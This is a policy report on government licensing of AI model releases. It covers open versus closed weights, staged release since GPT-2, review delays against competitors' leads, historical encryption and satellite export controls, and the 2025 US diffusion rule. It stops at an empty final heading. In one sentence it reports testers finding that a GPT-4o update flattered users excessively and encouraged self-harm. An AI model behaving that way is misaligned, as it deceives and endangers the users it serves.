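# How Licensing the Release of AI Models Affects Open-Weight Publication and Foreign Competition

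## What release licensing is and whom it affects

Release licensing is any formal or informal arrangement under which an AI developer needs a government's approval before releasing a model or transferring it abroad. Many governments already require such approval for new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. Until the mid-2020s, AI developers mostly decided for themselves when to release a model, to whom and in what form. Since then, the United States, the European Union and China have each adopted or drafted rules that affect these decisions, mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best at the time.

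These rules have to work in a market that crosses borders, on a product that anyone can copy as a file. A government that holds back a dangerous model may prevent harm, or it may just send users to a substitute (another model good enough for the same task) from a developer it has no power over. Laboratories and governments then adjust to each other's choices. It is an open question whether they reach an equilibrium, in which none of them would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

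When a laboratory releases or withholds a model, it is mainly releasing or withholding the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A model has open weights if anyone may download, run and modify them. The training data and code may stay private, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the looser term "open source". People can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, so the provider can monitor use and withdraw access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a US laboratory that publishes its weights, describes a path from monitored access to publication, with an intermediate step in which customers retrain the model through a service while the company keeps the weights. Staged release means following such a path, starting with selected users and later including wider groups.

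### GPT-2, the early example

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, though no government had asked it to stage the release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that OpenAI released the smallest of four versions (124 million parameters) in February, the next (355 million) in May, a third (774 million) in August and the full model (1.5 billion) in November. The company feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and began to speak of a "staged release" only in May.

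Four research groups got early access to an OpenAI model under a contract much like a licence. They could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it on. They had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds alone.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the model. A group at Brown University did publish its version, partly to show that replication was possible. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its release schedule to give the field a test case.

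OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 does not show clearly whether withholding a model prevents misuse. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger was never large. Some competitors followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which held back the large versions of their own text generator, Grover. Others undercut the delay by matching GPT-2 before OpenAI released it in full. Competitors could react in either way when a government withholds a model.

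Staged release also depends on early recipients not sharing the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, because auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

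### From voluntary testing to a licence

Government interventions vary widely in force, and voluntary testing is among the lightest. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, allows developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A clause in the order disclaims any mandatory licence.

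Conditions on release go further by requiring the developer to test, document or report before it releases a model. The developer does not need permission to release, but officials can punish it afterwards if it has not met the conditions. The EU's AI Act works largely this way.

The strictest form of licensing lets an authority refuse the licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and take three US agencies as models. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its production. The drug regulator follows a medicine through several stages of research before reviewing it for the market. The nuclear regulator issues one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. For AI, Mark and Scher consider requiring separate approvals for training a model, opening a service to customers and publishing the weights.

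In practice, a release that needs a licence has to wait until an official acts, while a release subject only to conditions goes ahead even if the official does nothing.

The definition of release licensing has to include informal arrangements, because a nominally voluntary framework can work like a license requirement. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the American framework is voluntary in name only, because companies that do not cooperate face the threat of export controls. The Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, likewise considers the limited preview and later clearance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be government approval in practice.

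Export control is separate from release licensing. It requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. A laboratory that fails to get an export licence can still sell its model at home, whereas a domestic release licence applies whoever the users are. The provider of a closed model can refuse foreign accounts and still serve domestic users. A publisher of weights can't separate the two groups, because a file on a public website is available everywhere, so an export rule for weights amounts to a rule about publishing them at all. Encryption researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Mark and Scher recount how Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, told a US court that the export rules left him "not free to teach" his own algorithm.

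### Why the same rule weighs more on open weights

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between closed and open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers found that an April update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that year, because users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month and no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing their copies.

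A reviewer can approve a closed model for certain customers, with certain filters, and change the terms if something goes wrong, but approval of open weights is final. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a dangerous model does one unit of harm a month and that officials need a month to notice. Withdrawing a closed model stops the harm at one unit. Open weights keep adding harm until an equally capable model is available for download anyway, so if that takes four months, the total is four units. A reviewer who would accept a 10% chance of danger in the closed model should then accept only 2.5% in the open one, and less than 1% if the wait is a year. With other figures, the reviewer should still be stricter about open weights as long as the wait is longer than the time officials need to notice the harm.

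Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would set the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, and would judge open-weight models by what a well-resourced attacker could make of them through further training. The usual tools for medium risks (identity checks on customers, filters on inputs and outputs, oversight of deployments) all require the developer to control the service. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company whose support for stricter treatment is worth taking seriously because it publishes open weights itself.

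MacCarthy thinks people overstate the contrast between open and closed models. Customers can also strip the safeguards from closed models by retraining them through the provider's service, and a ban on dangerous weights could cover the websites and cloud companies from which most people would get them. This is a fair point about ordinary businesses, but such a ban would not affect copies already on private machines.

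A reviewer has little reason to object to an open model that can do no more than the models people can already download, because publishing it adds little risk, while a frontier closed model may well deserve a harder review. Thinking Machines defended the release of its model Inkling on the grounds that it added little risk. It had trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open models.

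Publishers lose control of a model once they release its weights, so any requirement a regulator sets has to be met before release. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation of the ten most downloaded open text-model families of 2025. By the summer of 2026, some publishers had begun to stage their releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, and that the company conceded it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

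Licensing also adds compliance costs, which open-weight publishers may have less revenue to cover. Once weights are public, any cloud company can host the model and sell access if the terms allow it, so the publisher has to compete for revenue from its own model. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, a piece of investor research, describes Mistral and Stability AI as earning their money from hosting, support and help with deployment. This suggests that publishers often earn less per model than closed laboratories do, though Sacra's account of business plans doesn't measure the difference. Alibaba, Google, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft, which all appear in Casper and colleagues' top ten, can afford a review, but they may still decide that a model they give away isn't worth the expense.

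### What 30 days of delay cost

If a model leads its nearest substitute by 120 days, a 30-day review that starts when the model is ready uses up a quarter of the lead. The share lost is the length of the review divided by the length of the lead, so the same review can take a negligible share of a long lead or all of a short one.

| Lead over the nearest substitute | Share used by a 30-day review | Lead remaining |
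|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | none |
| 60 days | 50% | 30 days |
| 120 days | 25% | 90 days |
| 200 days | 15% | 170 days |
| 300 days | 10% | 270 days |

The 120-day lead is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Estimates vary with the measure used, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach its level, so a 30-day review would use up 29% of the lead. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model about six months older, in which case the review would use up about 16%.

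Frontier models' lead over open-weight models in hacking skills has been shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. As competitors catch up, a 30-day review takes up a larger share of the lead, 14 to 25% now compared with 10 to 17% before.

If a rival faces the same review, both lose a month and the gap between them does not change, so the relevant lead is over the nearest substitute that is not subject to review. A laboratory that would have spent the month on its own testing loses less than 30 days. These are shares of time, which may differ from shares of revenue.

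Open-weight publishers may have much shorter leads over one another. GLM-5.2 was out by 17 June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If each model overtook the last, which the dates alone don't prove, a 30-day review would have taken up roughly all of each lead.

### Who responds, and how to recognise displacement

Domestic laboratories, open-weight publishers and foreign developers all have to decide how to respond to a licensing rule. These groups overlap. OpenAI sells closed models and has also published weights, while Z.ai is both an open-weight publisher and, from an American point of view, a foreign developer. A developer under the rule can comply, delay the release, withhold weights it would otherwise have published, or publish from another country. Developers the rule doesn't cover can carry on as before and gain customers from restricted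 rivals.

Displacement is the movement of developers, users or releases to jurisdictions or forms of release that a rule does not cover. Other movement is easily mistaken for displacement, because much of it was under way before any rule existed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) traces OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases to the GPT-2 decision of 2019. A laboratory that does not publish the weights of its next model after a licensing law passes may be continuing a similar retreat.

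Any estimate of a rule's effect should account for timing. The narrower gap that AISI found rests partly on GLM-5.2, which came out within about two weeks of the American order of 2 June 2026, far too soon for the order to have caused it. A comparison starting in June would therefore credit the order with a trend from the year before. The comparison should also use the same measure throughout. While the gap in hacking skills narrowed, the gap in overall capability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Developers may also rush to release models before a rule takes effect, which makes releases look scarce in the months that follow.

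Comparing developers under the rule with developers outside it is useful, but it can overstate the rule's effect because the outside developers may gain from the rule. Suppose a review lowers American laboratories' market share by 5 percentage points and Chinese laboratories gain all 5. Subtracting one change from the other gives 10 points, twice the actual shift. A better comparison is with customers or kinds of model that the rule does not cover, such as models just below its capability threshold.

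Developers release only a few frontier models a year, so statistics will rarely be enough to show whether licensing pushes releases or customers abroad, and the details of individual cases are more informative. Good evidence of displacement would be a developer releasing a model abroad after scheduling the release at home, customers naming the restriction as their reason for switching, or a shift abroad that reverses when the government lifts the rule.

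## Earlier licensing of encryption software and satellites

The United States has twice licensed exports of a commercial technology as if it were a weapon and later loosened the rules. It treated most encryption software as a munition until 1996 and tightly limited its export until 2000. It put commercial satellites back on its munitions list in 1999 and took most of them off in 2014.

The State Department licenses exports of anything on the munitions list, while the Commerce Department keeps a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested, compares the two licensing systems. The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on a licence and could refuse it on very general grounds. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, and the law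 required it to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. The State Department could ignore foreign availability.

### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to ease the export of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it probably came from political bargaining.

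The 40-bit keys allowed in exported software soon proved weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to decrypt a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. The work took eight days. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. The same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES).

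Encryption limited to 40 bits was too weak for customers, but intelligence agencies still had reason to dislike it. Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that an agency has a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording, so any encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a serious obstacle.

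### Why Americans got the export version

No US law restricted encryption within the country, but many Americans still used the weaker versions made for export. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption and offered a weaker one for download, because people abroad could download it too. Most American users downloaded the weaker one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. US customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

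Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining it cost much more. US technology companies also made about half their sales abroad. Diffie and Landau add that if companies had sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers would have known they were getting an inferior one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy, since it had no power over domestic use.

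Uncertainty made companies even more cautious. The reasons for refusing a licence could be classified, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on licences, would not promise approval for a product that did not exist yet. Officials told one company that approval to use its own encrypted software with its foreign offices would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Another company removed all cryptography from a product, including login features that the rules exempted. The National Research Council judged that small firms, without lawyers or contacts in Washington, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

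Companies that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had legal ways around the rule. A US firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, a leading US maker of encryption software, announced a partnership with the Chinese government in which Chinese scientists would develop new encryption software.

### What the surveys of foreign products counted

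Critics of the controls relied heavily on a running count of foreign encryption products that Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, began in 1993. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the count to 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Of these, at least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES.

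These figures count products regardless of sales. Hoffman and colleagues did not update the American count, which was 963 in 1997, so the survey can't show whether the foreign share was growing. The internet was booming, and companies everywhere would have launched encryption products even without US controls. The team also had an interest in the result. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, partly funded the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for a US security software company.

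The quality of foreign products was also disputed. Hoffman and colleagues judged them comparable to American products on average. The National Research Council had read brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found products that accepted dangerously short keys, in one case a single character, though it had no reason to think that similar American products were better. Its stronger objection was that most foreign products were separate security programs, while customers preferred encryption built into software they already used. In January 1996, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not find any general-purpose program with encryption made by a non-US manufacturer.

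The best evidence of displacement concerns a single company. Brokat, a German firm that barely existed in 1994, offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market and a 20-person office in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the restriction had given it a way into a much larger business. Foreign firms could also gain without taking customers from American vendors. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold an add-on that gave exported US browsers 128-bit encryption.

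Official studies disagreed about how much the export controls harmed US industry. The Commerce Department and the NSA concluded in 1996 that US software still dominated world markets, although the controls might have discouraged companies from improving their products' security features. In 1998 a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which included industry representatives, called the damage to US industry "palpable". The studies may have differed partly because internet commerce grew quickly between 1996 and 1998, and partly because the NSA was judging controls that protected its own eavesdropping.

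The National Research Council took a middle position. It accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap left by American products. But it could not narrow its estimate of the affected market beyond a range from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. A foreign customer who expects licensing trouble may never invite an American company to bid, so the lost sale goes unrecorded.

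On this evidence, the controls pushed some specialised business abroad and left many users worldwide with weaker encryption, but by 1999 they had not caused a widespread move of customers or companies away from the United States.

### Foreign availability as grounds for lifting a control

Surveys of foreign products could have mattered legally only under the Commerce Department's rules. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to that department's list, but the same order suspended the foreign-availability provisions for encryption. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The Commerce Secretary could still take foreign products into account but did not have to act on them. The order also ruled out arguing foreign availability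 in court, on the grounds that the facts were classified.

This can be defended, since a foreign product on a list may be badly made or little used, and an American one with better distribution could still do more to spread encryption. But the order left exporters with no way to test the government's judgement. Under current law, before controlling an emerging technology, officials must again consider its development in foreign countries, along with the control's effect on development in the United States and how well it would limit the technology's spread (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

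### Bernstein and the licence to publish

Under the 1996 rules, putting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from obtaining it. It was never very clear which precautions were enough. In 1994, a State Department official had suggested either blocking computers outside the United States and Canada or changing the file's name every few minutes and posting the current name beside a notice that only Americans and Canadians should use the file.

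Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. It turned a hash function, which reduces a text to a short fingerprint, into a means of encryption. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction was absurd. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

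In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the code is expression that the First Amendment protects. A licence to publish it is then a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. US courts tolerate such licensing only with three safeguards:

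- officials must decide within a short, fixed time;
- a court must be able to review the decision promptly;
- the government must go to court itself and carry the burden of proof.

A court ruled against the encryption licensing rules because they gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges called their holding narrow and did not extend it to all software, so a licence that limited officials' discretion and included the missing safeguards might have survived.

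Judge Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who export it want a working program and have no interest in discussing it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, but not that they were unlawful for everyone.

Neither view became settled law. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug of the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to Diffie and Landau, the rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and then persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. The opinion is therefore not a precedent. It also concerned code that people can read, and people cannot read model weights.

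### The reform of 2000

The new rules appeared on 14 January 2000 in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). After a technical review, companies could now export encryption of any key length to non-government customers, and could export widely sold retail products to governments too. If an exporter heard nothing within 30 days of submitting a complete application, it could go ahead with sales to non-government customers. The embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

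Publishers of source code got better terms. They could post code publicly without review if they sent the Bureau the web address or a copy by the time of release, and an email was enough. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone. A publisher did not break the rules merely because someone in an embargoed country might download the file. The government had replaced a licence requirement with a notice requirement, a step towards the full exemption for published weights in its 2025 rule on AI models.

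Foreign competition was one of several causes of the reversal. Diffie and Landau attribute it mainly to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made information harder to contain. Open-source software made containment harder still, since foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without it. They also describe domestic pressures, including a bill to loosen the controls that had cleared five House committees and the government's wish to buy ordinary commercial software secure enough for its own use. Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in selling encryption.

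The last steps in loosening encryption controls look like a contest between governments. In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, to decontrol mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, and hoped that members without controls would restrict anything stronger. European support faded after revelations about US eavesdropping on commercial traffic. The Bureau promised in its January 2000 rule to protect American exporters if the European Union loosened its controls. The EU did so in June, for trade among its members and with a group of close partners, and the United States followed in July. Once a large competitor had loosened its controls, a government that kept strict licensing would have put its own companies at a disadvantage.

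### Satellites on the munitions list

Congress tightened satellite licensing after two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed. The satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped China investigate the failures, and officials feared that this advice would improve Chinese missiles. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), Congress responded in 1998 by returning commercial satellites to the munitions list, only two years after they had moved to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. The change took effect in 1999. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern the list.

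The European manufacturer Alcatel Space saw an opportunity and began to market a satellite without US-controlled parts in 2002. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. Chinese rockets could launch these satellites, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* cites an estimate that one Chinese launch bid was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. The first of these satellites was launched in China in April 2005.

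Meanwhile the American share of the satellite market fell, though estimates of the decline differ. Mowry (2000), in the trade-magazine column *Common Ground*, counted new contracts. Hoffner reports figures from a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Other estimates appeared in The Space Review and in Breaking Defense, whose figures came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

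| What the figure covers | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |
| Satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) | Air Force study, in Hoffner |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | The Space Review |
| Space commerce | about 70% | under 30% (by 2008) | Breaking Defense |

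All four figures show a large drop, but their starting points differ by up to 20 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole decline in the Air Force study. Mowry's figure has the advantage of measuring orders, which respond to a rule at once, but it covers only seven months. If customers had ordered 20 satellites in that time, each order would have moved the share by five points.

### Did the rule cause the decline?

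Hoffner thinks the licensing rule has taken too much of the blame. The industry's revenue statistics record a satellite in the year of its launch, usually three years or more after the order. The high American share of 1996 to 1998 therefore came largely from satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, when, by his account, satellites were also on the munitions list. (Another essay in The Space Review dates complete State Department control only to the years before 1992, so the earlier period may have been a mixture.)

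By 2009 the American share was approaching its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Analysts in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) had doubted that some lost buyers would return. Because the rule stayed in force, it can't explain both the fall and the recovery unless its effect faded. Still, the share might have been higher without the rule. Breaking Defense described the industry as depending almost entirely on US military purchases, and if the revenue figures include those, they could hide continuing losses abroad.

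Weak demand, rather than licensing, might explain why American satellite manufacturers lost market share. The dot-com crash bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. A slump that reduced every manufacturer's sales equally would not change market shares, so weak demand explains the loss only if American manufacturers depended more than foreign ones on these customers. That is plausible because all three were American companies.

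European governments also helped their own industry. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reported that the European and French space agencies had paid for part of the development of Thales Alenia's ITAR-free satellite. The subsidy and the US rule probably both contributed to the satellite, since the rule gave the agencies a reason to fund a design that avoided it. Europe had other motives for building up its space industry, including jobs and its own navigation system, Galileo.

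Exchange rates fit the timing well. The euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which made European satellites cheaper just as the rule took effect. By 2008 the euro was well above its January 1999 value. Because satellites launch three years or more after they are ordered, these changes would produce a low American share in the early 2000s and a recovery around 2010. This does not prove that currencies were responsible, but we can't distinguish the effect of the weak euro from that of strict licensing using the market-share figures.

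Surveys of companies give more direct evidence. In the Air Force study, firms blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. That was about 1% of total US space revenue. A 2014 Commerce Department study put the losses from 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion, or at most $500 million a year. These figures may be high because the companies were estimating their own losses from a rule they disliked. In the Commerce survey, about 20% said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products, and about 26% had avoided some exports. Only 23 companies, or 1.9%, had moved production or research abroad.

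The rule's effect is clearest in sales to China. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to US export rules since the change, and that Chinese operators had turned to European suppliers. But a State Department investigation found that the best-selling ITAR-free model from Thales, one of the European suppliers, contained American parts for which the suppliers had not obtained licences. By 2013 Thales had dropped its whole ITAR-free line.

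Congress allowed the move back to the Commerce list in the defence act for 2013, and it took effect in November 2014. Shephard Media's *Satellite 2013* (2013) reported that the plan covered most communications satellites and the less capable imaging satellites. Sales to China remained off limits, even of foreign satellites with American parts, so the reform did not test whether Chinese customers would have come back. The wider American recovery had come before the reform. American manufacturers very likely lost their Chinese business and some sales elsewhere because of the licensing rule, but it probably did not cause most of the temporary fall in their market share.

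### How model weights compare

Model weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy. The National Research Council observed that anyone can reproduce software cheaply and perfectly, so one copy taken abroad can supply unlimited users. A manufacturer has to build each satellite, so officials who approve one sale can still refuse the next.

Encryption software and satellites also had foreign substitutes, as model weights do. But the encryption case shows that an available substitute does not always mean a lost customer. Companies often stayed with a weaker American product because it was built into software they knew and came from a vendor that would support it. Businesses that want a supported AI service may likewise pass over a foreign model they could download for free.

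Officials could easily set a limit on encryption software by key length. They could send a company test data and a key, then check that the encrypted result was correct. The danger of an AI model depends on what people can get it to do, including after further training, and no single number measures that.

Training a frontier model also takes a great deal of money and computing power, whereas one student could write an encryption program. Foreign developers may therefore need much longer to produce a substitute for a model that a government withholds. Publishing the weights removes this delay, because anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without paying for the training.

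Frontier training also needs advanced chips, which are scarce. Cremean notes that US export controls on AI have concentrated on hardware. Chips could give the US government leverage over foreign models, much as American parts gave it leverage over Thales's satellites. It never had such leverage over encryption, which ran on ordinary computers.

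## The 2025 US export rule for model weights

The United States issued its first export control on model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, two days before anyone had to comply. The control was a small part of a regulation, mostly about advanced chips, that became known as the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the rule and its reasoning in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau is the successor to the agency that loosened the encryption rules in 2000.

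The government never enforced the provisions on weights. Unusually, they made the need for an export licence for a closed model depend partly on the best open-weight model published anywhere in the world.

### What the rule controlled

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). For a simple network, the Bureau counted six operations per parameter for each item of training data, two to compute an output and four to work out the correction. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or word fragments.

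The Bureau of Industry and Security used the number of training operations as a rough proxy for a model's capability. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities much easier.

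The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country, but made a general exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could store the weights anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, provided the storage met certain security standards.

Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, and the Bureau would start from a presumption of denial. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the unlisted countries included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union. Customers there could not hold a copy of an American model, but they could still use it through its developer's service, because the rule put no new restriction on that kind of access.

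The rule also covered closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export law. Gibson Dunn called this claim of jurisdiction "breathtaking" and expected few closed models above the threshold to fall outside it, but doubted whether foreign developers would know about it or comply.

### How the rule measured "powerful"

Published weights needed no licence, regardless of the model's size or where the downloader lived. A company could also train a published model further and export the result privately without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

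A second exemption covered closed models that the Bureau, in its introduction to the rule, described as "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Under the legal text, officials would identify the most advanced published model using an aggregate of common benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate was exempt. The control therefore began at 10²⁶ operations or at the estimate, whichever was higher.

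The exemption did not depend on the closed model's benchmark scores. A laboratory with efficient secret methods could qualify even if its model was better than any available for download. This was realistic, since the Bureau observed that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Conversely, a laboratory that had trained inefficiently could need a licence for a model worse than the best open one.

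Developers could classify their own models, relying on guidance from the Bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. They could also ask the Bureau for a ruling.

### An example with three closed models

Suppose three American laboratories own closed models A, B and C, and each wants to give a copy of its model's weights to a company in Singapore. At first, matching the best open model with published methods would take 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is below the fixed threshold, so the second exemption makes no difference. Then a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match.

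| Closed model | Training operations | Before the Chinese release | After the Chinese release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| B | 2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| C | 5 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The Chinese model needs no US licence because it is published. Its release also raises the limit on private retraining of open models. The rule set that limit at the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the moving estimate. With the estimate at 3 × 10²⁶, the limit triples to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

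The result could change if the Chinese laboratory had trained its model more efficiently, using only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and had published its method along with the weights. Anyone could then match the model with that many operations, which is below the fixed threshold, and A and B would still need licences. Under the rule, the estimate should not fall as algorithms improved. But that provision may have applied only to estimates officials had already made, and the text is unclear about how to treat a new model released with a new method.

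### Who had a reason to publish

The owner of model B could have escaped the licence requirement without waiting for China by publishing B. Most closed laboratories would have lost more than they gained by doing this. They could already sell access to foreign customers through their own services and keep weights in secure data centres in most countries. The rule mainly kept them from giving copies to companies based outside the listed countries. To regain that business, they would have had to give the model to everyone, including competitors.

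The incentive to publish was stronger for a developer whose business was supplying weights for customers to run on their own machines. Selling a private copy to a bank in Singapore required a licence that the Bureau would probably refuse, but publishing the same weights for anyone to download required no licence. Foreign developers covered by the rule could also leave US jurisdiction by publishing their weights, though this would have mattered only to developers who intended to comply with the rule.

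The method of counting operations also gave developers close to the threshold a reason to use open models for distillation, the common practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the closed model's own training operations to the total, whereas data from an open model added only the operations spent on generating it.

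The moving threshold gave publishers little reason to release anything. The owners of A and B gained from the Chinese release without contributing to it, while the Chinese laboratory gained nothing when controls on those models were lifted. If anything, it had helped two competitors. The threshold did let publishers abroad determine how long an American control lasted. Epoch AI later found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. With the same lag, and if training operations had tracked capability closely, a new frontier model would have stayed under control for about four months.

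### The case for leaving open weights alone

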